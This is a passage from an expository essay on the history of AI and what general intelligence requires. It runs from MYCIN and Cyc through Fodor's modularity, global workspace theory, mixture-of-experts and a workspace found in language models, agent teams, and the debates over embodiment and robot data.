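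MYCIN performed well at the task it was built for. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists assessed treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who or what had proposed them. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

MYCIN could fail completely just outside its subject. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before the treatment ended. A doctor knows that fluid loss is the urgent danger, but MYCIN had no rule about it and no representation of time or death from which to work this out. Researchers call this kind of failure brittleness.

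If machines fell short because they lacked common sense, one remedy was to write it down. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to do this, and over the following decades his staff entered millions of statements, such as that people have to be awake to eat. In one well-known case, Cyc failed to interpret a story correctly about a man, Fred, shaving in the morning. Its staff had entered the statement that people have no electrical parts. Because Fred was holding an electric razor, the program inferred that Fred-while-shaving had electrical parts, and output a question about whether he was still a person.

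As Cyc grew, its builders divided the knowledge into separate contexts to stop statements from contradicting one another. For example, Dracula is a vampire in the context of fiction, but there are no vampires in the context of real life. This made the knowledge manageable, but the program then had to choose the right context for each question, which is the problem of relevance again. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* reports that Cyc has attracted harsh criticism for achieving little with huge resources, and adds that a system also needs a mechanism for applying its knowledge to real problems. Cyc was thousands of times larger than MYCIN, yet both were brittle, so a shortage of facts can't fully explain the brittleness.

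### Fodor on perception and belief

Fodor offered a possible explanation in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), arguing that human perception is modular. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. The lines still look unequal after a person measures them, because the visual system does not use the person's knowledge that they are equal. Fodor called such a system informationally encapsulated. Encapsulation makes perception fast, because the system considers only a small, fixed range of information.

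Fodor thought belief works differently from the modules, because any fact people know could turn out to matter when they decide what to believe, as it can when scientists test a theory. Even botany could bear on astronomy if somebody found the connection. He concluded that psychology was likely to explain the modules as computation but unlikely to explain belief. If he was right, engineers could keep adding modules for decades without giving a machine the ability that makes people generally intelligent.

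The bridge player Dave inferred danger from a bystander's interest in the deal. His inference fits Fodor's account well, because a module for bridge would have excluded information about the bystander. In a footnote, McClelland wondered whether he had first heard the story in a seminar Fodor taught at MIT in 1982. He also considered fixing the program by adding a rule to always check for hints of an unexpected complication. The program would then have to constantly draw every possible inference from every aspect of the situation, and McClelland doubted that people do anything like this.

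The story supports Fodor's point that nobody could list all such cues beforehand, which is all he needs, but it doesn't prove anything stronger. Dave may have learned from years of tournaments that experts linger over difficult deals, so the cue may have been familiar to him. A programmer who had heard the story could also add an input for spectators. And people tell the story because Dave was unusually clever; many players would have missed the hint.

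### A society, an architecture or a stage

Researchers who accepted that the mind has many parts proposed several ways of joining them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder switches on Add, which uses Find, Get and Put. Builder competes with Wrecker, which tries to knock the tower down, and with agents for eating and sleeping. If an agent's subordinates stay in conflict for long, that agent weakens and a rival takes over. Minsky described how parts could compete for control, but he did not build the society as a working program. His account also hid much of the difficulty inside individual agents such as Find, which has to recognise a block in an untidy room.

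Others wrote cognitive architectures, programs meant to serve as a complete framework for a mind. Soar, which Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, checks all its if-then rules against one shared working memory. Every rule whose conditions match can act at once, and together the rules generate proposals for what to do next. If these don't settle the choice, Soar treats the choice as a smaller problem, searches for an answer, and stores the result as a new rule so that it need not search next time. John Anderson's ACT-R has separate modules for seeing, moving the hands, remembering facts and keeping track of goals. Each module places one item at a time in a small buffer, and a central set of rules can read only the buffers. One rule acts about every 50 milliseconds, which lets psychologists compare the program's timing with people's.

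McClelland judged in 2009 that neither architecture could have used the bystander's interest, although both have a place where information from different parts can be combined. Any rule can use any item in a shared memory, but someone must first supply both the item and the rule.

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars built his theory of consciousness, global workspace theory, around a shared workspace. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without access to each other's work. They compete to place information in the workspace, which has a small capacity. The workspace broadcasts that information to all of them, so the part that controls speech can report it and the part that plans movement can act on it. Baars compared the workspace to a lit stage in a dark theatre. On his account, encapsulated modules and wide-ranging thought belong to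 the same system, but the brain can integrate only a little information at a time.

### Attention and mixture-of-experts

Large language models approach the relevance problem differently. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through dozens of layers of units, each of which adds something to the vector. One part of the layer, called attention, compares the current token with every earlier token in the context window, scores each one, and copies in information from them in proportion to their scores. The weights that produce the scores come from training, so no programmer decides what counts as relevant.

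For a text of 1,000 tokens, one complete round of comparisons takes about 500,000 scores. For a million tokens it takes about 500 billion, though some models use shortcuts to avoid most of them. McClelland worried about the work of drawing every inference that an item might support, but computing a score takes far less work than that. The fact that anything could be relevant therefore doesn't by itself make belief impractical to compute. But a score can be wrong, and a bystander the text doesn't mention gets no score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites philosophers who argue that a version of the frame problem also arises for neural networks.

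Many large models contain components called experts, which sound like a return to modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, the block of units that follows attention in a layer has many alternative versions, the experts. A small network called a router gives each expert a score for the current token. The layer runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score:

output = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts.

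Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output for that vector, and gᵢ is that expert's share. The shares add up to 1. Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5, and the layer uses the top two. The usual formula turns 2.0 and 1.0 into shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer doesn't run the other two experts.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token to save computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them for any one token. In most layers its router picks 8 experts out of 256. The model can store as much as a very large network while using about as much computation as a much smaller one.

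These experts differ from Fodor's modules in almost every respect. They have no assigned subject, because the router and the experts learn together, and developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts. The French company Mistral found no obvious division of experts by topic when it tested its Mixtral model on texts about biology, philosophy and other subjects. The router's choices matched the form of the text, such as the indentation in computer code, more closely than its topic. Later models with more and smaller experts show more specialisation by subject. Even in those models, an expert receives a vector that already mixes information from the whole context, and it adds its output to the vector that every later layer uses. It is therefore not encapsulated, and an engineer can't take it out and test it alone as a working part.

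### A workspace inside a language model

Information can flow freely through attention in a language model, but this does not establish whether the model has anything like Baars's stage. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for one in several Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic. They began with people's ability to report conscious information, which psychologists use to identify it. They took no position on whether the models have experiences.

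To find what a model could report, they measured how a small change to the vector at one layer alters the vector at the last layer, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts and over all later positions in each text:

J = average of (change in final vector / change in vector at this layer).

J is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. Multiplying a layer's vector by J, and then by the weights the model uses to choose words, gives a ranked list of the words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. They call the few word-like directions active at any moment the J-space, which accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's vectors.

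The researchers then changed the contents of the J-space and observed the effect on the model's answers. In one test, they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it appeared in the J-space of the middle layers. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this, these swaps produced the matching new answer in 70 per cent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

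The swap might have worked only because the direction for "ant" happened to contain a little of the answer "6". The researchers checked this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, as it should if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. The researchers also built a separate representation of each hidden concept without using the lens, and divided it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, although it was only about a tenth to a seventh of the whole. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the J-space from changing in response.

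Another experiment tested the broadcast that Baars described. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way whether the prompt asked for the capital, the language or the continent, and the model answered for China each time. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked well for countries and poorly for numbers. The lens has directions only for concepts that a single token can name, so it may miss the form in which the model represents numbers. Alternatively, the model may handle numbers outside the workspace.

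Other processing did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when told to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the researchers erased the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. This hardly affected how well the model answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment or found answers in a text, even when they did it across the widest range of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it then had less to hold internally.

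The J-space also had limited capacity. About 25 word-directions were active at a time, but many belonged to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any layer. Attention partly makes up for this, because a model can look back at anything earlier in its context window, while a person's working memory fades within seconds.

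In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues assessed these results at Anthropic's invitation. Dehaene and Naccache had developed the brain version of Baars's theory, so they were well placed to judge the comparison but had an interest in its success. They called the finding a landmark. Their first draft also objected that the paper had not shown ignition, their term for the sudden, all-or-none jump in brain activity that occurs after about 250 milliseconds when a person becomes aware of something.

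Anthropic's researchers then fed the model blends of two country names in different proportions. As the proportions changed, the vector shifted smoothly in the early layers, but from about a third of the way through the model it switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and colleagues accepted this as a step towards ignition, but listed other differences from the brain. The model has no body or lasting memory of events, and the J-space uses the same units as everything else, whereas they expect the brain to have special neurons for the purpose. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public, which matters because most of the evidence came from a company studying its own products.

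The result answers part of Fodor's challenge. Nobody designed a workspace into these models, but training produced a common format in which one piece of information can serve many purposes and changing that information changes the conclusions. Gurnee and colleagues did not find that the rest of the model consists of encapsulated modules, so they confirmed only part of Baars's picture. The lens can show that the concept of the spider was in the J-space, but they don't know what causes a concept to enter it. How the model selects the concepts that matter, which Fodor considered the hardest question, is still unexplained.

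### When several agents beat one

Developers now also connect whole models. An agent, in this newer sense, is a language model that works in a loop: it takes an action such as a web search, reads the result and chooses its next action. The harness, the software that supplies tools and manages context, can strongly affect a single agent's results, as it has on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. It can also run several agents as a team, which can explore more possibilities at once. But each agent has only the information it has gathered itself and what the others put into messages, so combining agents raises the same problem as combining earlier modules.

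Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicated, and a program simply joined their outputs. In a centralized team, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralized team, the agents debated, and a hybrid team had both a leader and some direct discussion. Tools and prompts were the same throughout, and each team had roughly the same total computing budget as a single agent. One model was unavailable for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

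| Task | Success of one agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, the effect was −0.3 per cent. The effect depended mostly on whether the work could be divided. For a question about a company merger, one agent could read the news while a second searched official filings and a third studied the effect on operations, and a leader could then combine their findings. In the Minecraft game, an agent had to carry out steps in the right order to turn raw materials into an object. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps, by looking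 up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The recipe took an instant to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, but the team's discussion used up computation that the task needed.

A leader did improve integration in one respect. Single agents forgot or ignored something already established in about 16 to 25 per cent of cases, while centralized teams did so in 8.3 per cent. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication, misunderstood messages or failed to coordinate in 12.4 per cent of cases. Independent teams did badly on most tasks, partly because the design included no way to compare their answers or take a vote. On tasks that need only one answer and no interaction, voting can correct errors, and earlier studies found that larger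 teams did better.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. They reason that a capable agent leaves little to gain, while coordination still adds overhead. The rule predicted the outcome in 94 per cent of cases on the two task sets about software repair and the command line. But on the office tasks, one agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time and debating teams still did slightly better. The effect behind the threshold also lost statistical significance when the researchers accounted for their 260 results coming from only six task sets. Their full formula explained about 37 per cent of the variation in results, so 45 per cent is a rough guide at best.

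The cost of coordination grows faster than the team. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks observed that n people have n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 3 pairs for three people and 45 for ten. For teams of language models, Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns of reasoning to

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten, so doubling the team roughly triples the turns. With a fixed budget, each turn must then be shorter, and the researchers concluded that teams of more than three or four agents leave too little room for reasoning. The limit varies. In a smaller experiment with up to nine agents, one of Google's weaker models did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per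 agent in teams of about eight, but token use doesn't measure how good the applications were.

Mixing different models did not supply the missing ability either. On the web research tasks, centralized teams that combined strong and weak models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the strong model. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. A company that can buy more computation for a team than for one agent may get better results than a fixed budget allows. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents might also coordinate more efficiently by exchanging their internal vectors instead of text, but they did not test this.

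## Bodies and physical skill, from 1972

Every system described so far received its problems in a tidy form, such as typed sentences, chess positions or facts in a database. None of them had to find a cup on a crowded table and pick it up. Some philosophers and engineers thought this was why machines lacked general intelligence, but they made three different claims: that intelligence requires a body, that words have meaning only for a system that can perceive what they refer to, and that physical skill is much harder than it looks. These claims need separate evidence, because a machine without a body could turn out to be intelligent even if robots still handled objects badly.

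### Dreyfus on the body

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that people escape the endless regress of contexts because they have bodies. He held that "an involved, self-moving, material body", not an immaterial soul, sets a person apart from a machine.

Dreyfus drew his evidence from perception. A hazy film on an apple looks like moisture to someone who thinks the apple is fresh, and like dust to someone who thinks it is wax. A person who reaches for water and gets a mouthful of milk at first tastes neither, because the details make sense only after a correct guess about the whole. Dreyfus thought such guesses come from being in the middle of a meal with a body ready to drink, not from a list of facts. He argued that a computer had to take in each detail explicitly or not at all, and then build up the whole from the details. Wheels and arms would not help if the machine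 still applied strict rules to definite data. He accepted, however, that a robot made of parts sufficiently like a human's might be intelligent.

Speech recognition, one of Dreyfus's examples, has since become a test of his argument. Speech programs in the late 1960s could distinguish between 20 and 100 sound patterns, usually from a few speakers, and failed when the number grew. People use the expected meaning to tell similar sounds apart, as with "four candles" and "fork handles", and Dreyfus thought further progress was unlikely. But neural networks, which have no bodies, now transcribe speech from almost any speaker, using the surrounding words to identify unclear sounds. In training, they learned the interplay of part and whole that Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not have. His argument was stronger against hand-written rules than against computers in general.

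### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried to build intelligence from the body up. Earlier robots used their sensors to build an internal description of a room, planned a route through it, and then moved. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argued that the description was mostly unnecessary because "the world is its own best model", always up to date and complete. A robot that can look at the shelf again does not have to deduce that the teapot is still there, so the frame problem largely disappears for anything in view.

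His robots ran on layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors. The lowest layer of a robot called Allen treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle and added up the pushes:

push = Σ (direction away from obstacle i) / (distance to obstacle i)².

The robot Allen treated a wall one metre ahead as pushing it four times as hard as a chair two metres to its left, so it would back away and veer slightly to the right. A second layer made the robot wander by adding a pull in a new random direction every ten seconds or so. A third steered it towards distant places. The lowest layer, which avoided obstacles, kept working under the others, so Allen could cross a room and still dodge a person who stepped in front of it. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, chased moving objects using a program that fitted on one chip of 256 logic gates. The program could run at a few hundred steps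 a second, about as fast as a neuron can fire.

Brooks also argued from evolution that language and reasoning are fairly simple for a creature that can already move around and sense its surroundings. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He considered the opposite reading, that the fast progress after symbols appeared shows they were the key invention, but rejected it because robots based on symbols performed worse than his own.

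The approach worked well for insect-like behaviour, and iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, used similar ideas in its Roomba vacuum cleaner. But the approach did not lead to general intelligence. From 1993 his group spent about a decade on Cog, a humanoid robot intended to develop somewhat as an infant does, but Cog never came close to a toddler's abilities. Programmers still had to design each behaviour, and making the behaviours work together became harder as they added more.

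Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, based his approach on embodiment and situatedness, which means dealing directly with a changing environment. Oren Etzioni's reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, in effect separated the two. A program in an operating system or a database also acts, observes the result and copes with changes, and it costs much less than a robot. Etzioni therefore considered robots neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. The language-model agents that now search the web and repair software resemble what he proposed.

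Language models are the strongest evidence against the claim that intelligence requires a body. They write software, solve hard mathematics problems and explain why a plan might fail, although they have never moved. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) still hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Their main evidence is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. But all those agents also eat and sleep, so the examples can't show which shared feature matters.

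They also suggest that embodiment may be what separates "actual" general intelligence from the "simulated" kind that language models may already have. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because the intelligence of a bodiless machine that passed every test could still count as simulated. Their definition of an embodied system includes simulated systems that sense their environment and act on it. On a generous reading, Etzioni's software agents might almost qualify as embodied.

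### Moravec's paradox

Dreyfus noticed in 1972 that computers were best at what people considered the higher functions, such as logic, and worst at abilities people share with animals, such as recognising patterns. He also quoted Simon, who expected engineers to automate thinking long before flexible sensing and movement. The best-known version of this observation is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

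Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalls the shock of the early 1970s, when laboratories first connected cameras and mechanical arms to their reasoning programs. The programs had matched college freshmen at calculus and logic, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The contrast lasted into the 1990s. Two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

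Moravec used evolution to explain the contrast Bostrom later drew between vision and geometry. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved badly tended to die, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing and moving impress nobody because everyone can do them, and until recently people had no competitors to show how poorly they reason. Moravec estimated that an ordinary 1991 computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving.

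Critics object that the paradox depends on selected examples, which are either easy for people and hard for machines or the reverse. But many tasks are easy for both, such as telling whether a room is dark, and others are hard for both, such as forecasting share prices. People seldom mention these because they are unsurprising. Showing that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for machines would require a fair sample of tasks, and it is unclear what that sample would contain.

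The evolutionary explanation has exceptions too. Language is recent by evolutionary standards and no other animal has it in full, so it should have been easy for machines, but programmers failed to master it for half a century. Walking is ancient, yet four-legged robots now cross rough ground reliably. Another explanation for part of the pattern is that machines first learned what people had written down or could simulate. People have published trillions of words but hardly any records of touch, such as what a hand feels when it turns a key.

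Moravec expected robotics to be the fastest route to the hardest parts of intelligence. In his timetable, robots would learn by reward in the 2010s, rehearse tasks in simulation in the 2020s, and gain humanlike reasoning in the 2030s by joining their simulators to conventional reasoning programs. He thought this work would also supply the common sense that programs such as MYCIN lacked, but language models acquired much of it from text. His view that dependable physical skill would be very hard to build has held up better.

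### Symbol grounding

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a program could mean anything except to the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Harnad was asking how the symbols inside a system could have meaning, not whether the system understands anything, and that he was criticising rule-based symbolic programs rather than neural networks.

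Harnad thought the problem was solvable. A neural network would first learn from sensory input which features distinguish horses from everything else, and attach the word "horse" to that ability. It would learn "stripes" in the same way. Only a basic vocabulary would have to be learned from sensory input, because the system could learn other words from the ones it already knew. If it were told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise the first zebra it saw.

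Brooks's robots had that contact, but it is doubtful that they could have learned words from it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) cites an argument by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi that such robots could learn to recognise only individual things, which would be like learning a name such as "Fido" but not a general word such as "dog".

A language model trained only on text is like the person with the dictionary, but with an enormous dictionary. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies Harnad's conclusion to text, calling it ungrounded because many words get their meaning from experience of the world. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the neuroscientist Joe Paton asks how a language model could understand the word "grasp" if it has never grasped anything.

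But the structure of text reflects the structure of the world, and a model can learn some of it. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that a simple calculation on the internal vectors of Llama 2, a model trained on text, gave the approximate latitude and longitude of places around the world. A defender of Harnad can reply that these numbers are just more symbols, and that someone who knew where the places were had to interpret them.

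If the claim means that a system must perceive objects before it can use words for them correctly or reason with those words, language models have shown it to be wrong over a very wide range of subjects. The claim could also mean that the words have no meaning for the machine itself, which good performance cannot settle. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) makes a similar objection to a robot that successfully links words to objects. It argues that because people defined the robot's success and chose its settings, the robot only models communication, much as a model of lactation might model milk production without producing milk. The paper separates several problems called grounding and considers only some of them solvable.

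Most leading models now learn from pictures as well as text, so they no longer learn words only from other words. Opinions differ on whether this gives them what they lacked. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that neither multiple senses nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's vectors to refer to things in the world. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), a preprint by a lawyer, counts grounding among the things that larger models alone will not supply, and says that an agent with ungrounded symbols could not be a witness. But people also learn much of what they know secondhand, and someone who has never been to Peru can still reason about its exports.

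### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes an argument about the amount of data instead of its meaning. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and LeCun assumes that each carries roughly one byte a second. The total is therefore

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

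At one megabyte a second, the total would be half as large. For a large language model, LeCun assumes about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. By this count, a small child has already seen as much data as the model has read, which is nearly all the useful public text. He concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

In early 2024 LeCun assumed that a child takes in 20 megabytes a second and that a model is trained on 20 trillion bytes of text, which gave the child more than fifty times as much data. His later figures make the two amounts about equal, so the argument is now that text was hard to collect and video is plentiful, rather than that the child has seen more.

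The number of bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what arrived a moment earlier, as when a child looks at a wall. LeCun answers that learning from raw data depends on redundancy, since a system can learn to predict one part of a scene from another only if the parts are related. This is a reasonable defence of video as training material, but it relies on the same redundancy that makes the byte count a poor measure of knowledge.

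People blind from birth raise a more direct difficulty, because they receive almost none of the 10^14 bytes, yet blindness alone does not prevent normal intelligence. They also know about the visible world. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults what animals look like. The groups agreed substantially on size, shape and skin texture. They disagreed most about colour, although sighted people find colour easiest to put into words. The blind participants seemed to work out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived, instead of memorising descriptions.

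So a huge stream of visual data is not necessary for human intelligence. This weakens LeCun's calculation but doesn't refute his broader view, since blind children also explore by touch, hear where things are and move through space. It is also weak evidence against Dreyfus. Children with severe forms of spinal muscular atrophy usually have normal intelligence, even though many never walk. But they can see, hear and direct other people to act for them. No known person has grown up with neither senses nor movement, so human cases cannot show whether intelligence could develop without a body.

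### Robots that use language models

In a recent post quoted by technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Brooks says the term "Embodied AI" is having its "moment in the sun". Much of the new interest comes from vision-language-action models, which usually start as language models that have also been trained on images. Software cuts each camera picture into small squares and turns each square into a vector. The model processes these vectors together with vectors for the words of an instruction, such as "put the plate in the sink". It uses attention to relate the words to the squares, then outputs a movement.

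RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, divided the range of each kind of movement into 256 steps so that it could choose a movement as it would choose a token. If a gripper can move up to 10 centimetres left or right at a time, each step is about 0.8 millimetres, and step 192 means about 5 centimetres to the right. Newer models such as π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, start with random numbers and refine them in several rounds into a smooth burst of movement lasting up to about a second. For training, people steer robots by remote control, and the model learns to imitate the resulting movements.

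RT-2's knowledge from text and pictures on the web carries over to controlling a robot. On objects, backgrounds and surroundings absent from its robot data, RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a predecessor that had not learned from the web. A robot can follow an instruction about a toy dinosaur even if no operator ever picked one up. But recognising the dinosaur is easier than lifting it, and the web contains no record of the forces needed to lift it.

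In 2025 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a version of π0 on tasks and objects of their own choosing. Over more than 300 trials, the robot completed about 42 per cent of a task on average. It coped with many unfamiliar objects but sometimes froze halfway. It had no memory of earlier steps, because it chose each movement from the current camera pictures alone.

Physical Intelligence reported better results that year for π0.5, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Performance rose as the company increased the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104, and with 104 the model did about as well as one trained in the test homes. The company ran these tests itself and gave credit for partly finished tasks. Later in 2025, an entry built on π0.5 won a contest of 50 long household tasks in simulation with a score of 26 per cent,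 which also included partial credit.

The success of language models is consistent with the claim about physical skill and, if anything, supports it. Models could explain in detail how to load a dishwasher well before robots could do it dependably in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### The robot data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots lack data. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, or a little over a year. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate it would need about 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data.

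Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering, with explicit geometry and physics, to make robots good enough for paid work, then collecting data while they do it. Self-driving cars are a precedent. Waymo's system has had far more practice than a human driver needs, with more than 200 million miles driven on real roads, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

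The size of the gap depends on the unit. Counted in bytes, as LeCun does, 10,000 hours of video at two megabytes a second come to 7 × 10^13 bytes, nearly as much as the language model's text, so robots would hardly be short of data. But neither hours nor bytes measure variety, and the π0.5 result suggests that variety matters a great deal, so a thousand hours in one kitchen may teach a robot less than ten hours in each of a hundred kitchens.

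Brooks thinks much of the data is the wrong kind. In a 2025 essay on humanoid robots, he criticised companies that hoped to teach dexterity by training models on videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors of the most sensitive types, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and video records nothing they detect. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person with numb fingertips took about four times as long as usual to light a match. He adds that speech and image recognition benefited from decades of work on capturing sound and pictures in a useful form, and that touch has no comparable tradition.

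One reply is that vision can replace more of touch than Brooks allows. Surgeons spent years stitching tissue with remote-controlled robots that gave them little or no sense of touch, and the person with numb fingers did eventually light the match. But they had already learned about forces with hands that could feel, and a robot that starts with video lacks that experience.

Simulation is another way around the shortage, because a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, faster than real time. In 2019 OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated practice to teach a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The simulator randomly varied the friction, cube size and other properties, so that the real world would look like one more variation. With the real hand, the system succeeded 60 per cent of the time when the cube was partly scrambled and 20 per cent when it was as scrambled as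 possible. Simulation has worked much better for walking, as Goldberg accepts. A foot on the ground is easier to simulate than fingers on a plastic bag, whose behaviour depends on small details of friction and bending.

### World models and V-JEPA 2

Video may also help by teaching a robot to predict what happens next, rather than how to move. A system that makes such predictions, often about the results of an action, is called a world model. A robot with a good world model can try out movements in prediction before making them. Moravec described almost the same idea in 1991, imagining a kitchen robot that rehearsed making beef Stroganoff many times in simulation and learned not to bang its elbow on the cabinet.

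One way to build a world model is to predict every pixel of the next video frame. LeCun objects that this wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns the visible part of a video into vectors that summarise it, and a second network, the predictor, uses them to guess the vectors for a hidden part. Training reduces

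error = | predictor(encoder(visible part)) − encoder′(hidden part) |.

The system can ignore the leaves if the summary omits them. But if the encoder gave every video the same vector, prediction would be perfect but useless. To avoid this, the encoder for the hidden part, encoder′, is a slowly updated copy of the main encoder, and the training step does not adjust it directly.

Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, or about 114 years. Meta then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a predictor that also takes the robot's movements into account. The robot receives a picture of the desired result. The program samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts the vectors each would lead to, and measures their distance from the vectors of the goal picture. It concentrates the next round of samples around the best ones and repeats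 this several times. The robot then makes the best movement and looks again.

The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, and ran each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, an earlier model that imitates human operators.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
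| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For the last two tasks, the robot also received pictures of intermediate stages, which may be why it placed the cup more often than it completed the separate grasping task. The results partly address Goldberg's objection, since a large amount of ordinary video cut the required robot data to a few days' worth, but they don't address Brooks's, because both objects were easy to hold and the system had no sense of touch.

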